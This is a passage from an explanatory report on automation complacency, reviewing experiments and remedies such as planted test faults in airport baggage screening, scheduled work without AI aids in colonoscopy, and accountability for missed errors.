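Switching too often may also harm performance. In another experiment that Morrison's report describes, automation took over the steering for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in 20 minutes. People performed worse when there were more switches. The effect seemed smaller when they chose when to switch, but the analysis was preliminary.

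A larger study did not reproduce the benefit of returning the gauges to people. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, assigned 60 people to five groups, four of which took over the gauges halfway through. The manual period had no significant effect. The study mainly compared two versions of the simulation software on two kinds of screen, and people's monitoring differed between the versions. The benefit may therefore depend on details such as how easily people can see a fault. The early experiments, with perhaps six people in each group, may also have overestimated it.

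Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 on the broader idea of adaptive automation, in which people and machines exchange tasks as conditions change. Adaptive automation reduced people's workload and moderately improved performance and safety. But it also includes machines that take over work when a person is overloaded, which could produce these benefits without making anyone better at noticing errors a machine misses.

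Periods of manual work may help people less when they have only one task, since no competing work draws their attention away. A mammogram reader might instead search less because most unmarked images are healthy. Reading a few cases without the software would give that reader no reason to change if none of them contained cancer.

### Planting threats in airport baggage

Airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of bags all day, and most will never see a real bomb. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the machine displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without the inserted picture. If the screener clears the bag, the machine reports the miss. The system records the results so that managers can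 see who needs more training.

These seeded faults give screeners targets to find and reveal misses they would otherwise never discover. The plant experiment offers some indirect support for the method, because students who had met a single unannounced fault during the test did much better on the next one.

Experiments on rare targets also give a reason to expect a benefit, but they don't show how large it would be. The simulated baggage search mentioned earlier compared targets in 1% of bags with targets in 50%, and no airport could put a fictional weapon in half of all bags. A machine that inserts one in every 50 bags raises the share only from almost none to 2%, a much smaller change than the one tested.

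Feedback could make people either more or less likely to miss rare targets. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the effect of rarity was stronger when people got feedback after every trial, but most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Threat image projection mainly gives feedback about bags that contained a planted threat, which might keep screeners willing to report threats.

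The method becomes more complicated when the machine also has an automated explosives detector, which draws a frame around suspicious material. If every planted explosive has a frame, screeners practise responding to frames and learn to ignore the rest of the image. To keep them searching the whole image, the system also has to plant explosives without frames. Some of these should be in bags where the detector has framed something harmless, since mammogram readers missed more cancers when the program had marked only the wrong areas.

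How many planted explosives should lack a frame is a matter of judgement. Suppose that a screener sees 1,000 bags in a shift, 20 of them with a planted explosive, and that the detector misses one real explosive in ten. If the planted explosives lack a frame at the same rate, only two will lack one, which gives the screener little practice. If half of them lack a frame, the screener gets ten chances to find one but may conclude that the detector is much less reliable than it is. That could be acceptable if it leads to a more careful search, but the search will take longer and may produce more false alarms.

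Airports can also use planted images to measure whether the detector makes screeners worse at finding what it misses. An airport could randomly assign screeners to machines with the detector's frames switched on or off, then insert the same unframed explosives into the bag images on both. The difference in detection would show any loss on unflagged threats during ordinary work. The result would apply to real explosives only if the planted ones looked realistic, because screeners might otherwise learn to recognise how the software inserts images.

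Other workplaces would need a reliable way to remove the test cases they plant. A software team could add a bug to a pull request and block the merge until the reviewer had finished. A hospital could mix old mammograms with known cancers into a reader's list, but it would have to make sure that nobody recalled a patient because of one. Both would also take up experts' time, so the practice would have to improve detection of real bugs and cancers enough to justify it.

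### Scheduled work without the aid

Planted faults are meant to keep operators alert while they use an automated aid, and scheduled work without the aid is meant to preserve the skill they need when it is off or fails.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually both in training and on ordinary flights, for example when the workload was low.

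This advice is mainly about controlling the aircraft, not detecting faults that an automated system fails to announce. The two skills may be connected, since people who had steered by hand in Kessel and Wickens's experiment later noticed changes better than people who had only watched. But in Manzey's plant experiment, students who had used the most automated aid did worse only at the job it had done for them. This suggests practising whatever the aid does. For a radiologist or code reviewer, that means searching whole images or programs without the aid's marks, as well as making the final decision without help.

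The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively, according to Pedersen and colleagues. Teaching doctors how an aid works and where it fails is sensible, but it is not the same as having them work regularly without it.

The colonoscopy studies do not show that scheduled unaided work preserves the ability to find polyps, because none compared endoscopists assigned to such work with others assigned to constant use of AI. Regular unaided work did not prevent the drop in Poland, whatever caused it. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who showed no significant loss, did their last set of colonoscopies, on average, only about ten months after their first. If months of AI use caused little or no loss, unaided practice had little to prevent, but the same may not be true after years of constant use.

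A proper trial would randomly assign experienced endoscopists either to use AI for every procedure or to work without it one day a week. After a year or more, the researchers would compare how well the two groups perform without AI.

Such a trial would have to be large. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the polyp detection rate from 30% to 35%. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives roughly 1,370, about twice as many. A trial that compared different groups of endoscopists would need even more, because some endoscopists find many more polyps than others. It would be cheaper to test everyone on the same recorded videos, in which the researchers know where the polyps are. This would measure whether people recognise a polyp on the screen, but not whether they steer the camera to where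 one is hidden.

Until there is such a trial, the case for scheduled practice rests on the general finding that people lose skills they do not use, and on the small downside of trying it. The downside is that, if the aid helps, patients examined on unaided days get a slightly worse examination unless someone checks the recording with the aid afterwards.

### Making people answer for what they miss

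Participants in the 1992 gauge experiment were not told how much a missed fault mattered, so they may have had good reason to check the gauges only occasionally. Holding people accountable for missed faults makes each check more worthwhile.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors with an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the other participants. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to people's belief that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Accountability may therefore reduce omission errors by giving people a reason to stay vigilant, which a warning about the aid does not necessarily do.

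Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did not find the same result when they tested professional pilots. Pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's request to justify their decisions may have made little difference.

Paying people for accuracy does not always reduce over-reliance either. A bonus made no difference in the Google DeepMind experiment, but those participants were reading an explanation of each verdict. Extra effort may help someone who has stopped looking at a gauge more than someone who has read a wrong explanation and believes it.

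How carefully people check also depends on what they are held accountable for. A hospital that holds radiologists to a target number of mammograms per hour gives them a reason to search unmarked images less carefully, even if it also tells them that accuracy comes first. If people are rewarded only for the faults they find, they can improve their score by reporting everything doubtful, so an employer would have to count false alarms as well as misses.

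It would also have to find the misses. A cancer that both the program and the reader overlooked may not be discovered until a year or two later, and many bugs are never traced to the person who approved the code. Planted faults would provide a score within days, but two readers' scores on 20 planted cancers may differ only by chance. If one reader found 16 and another found 13, for example, the difference would be too small to justify treating them differently.
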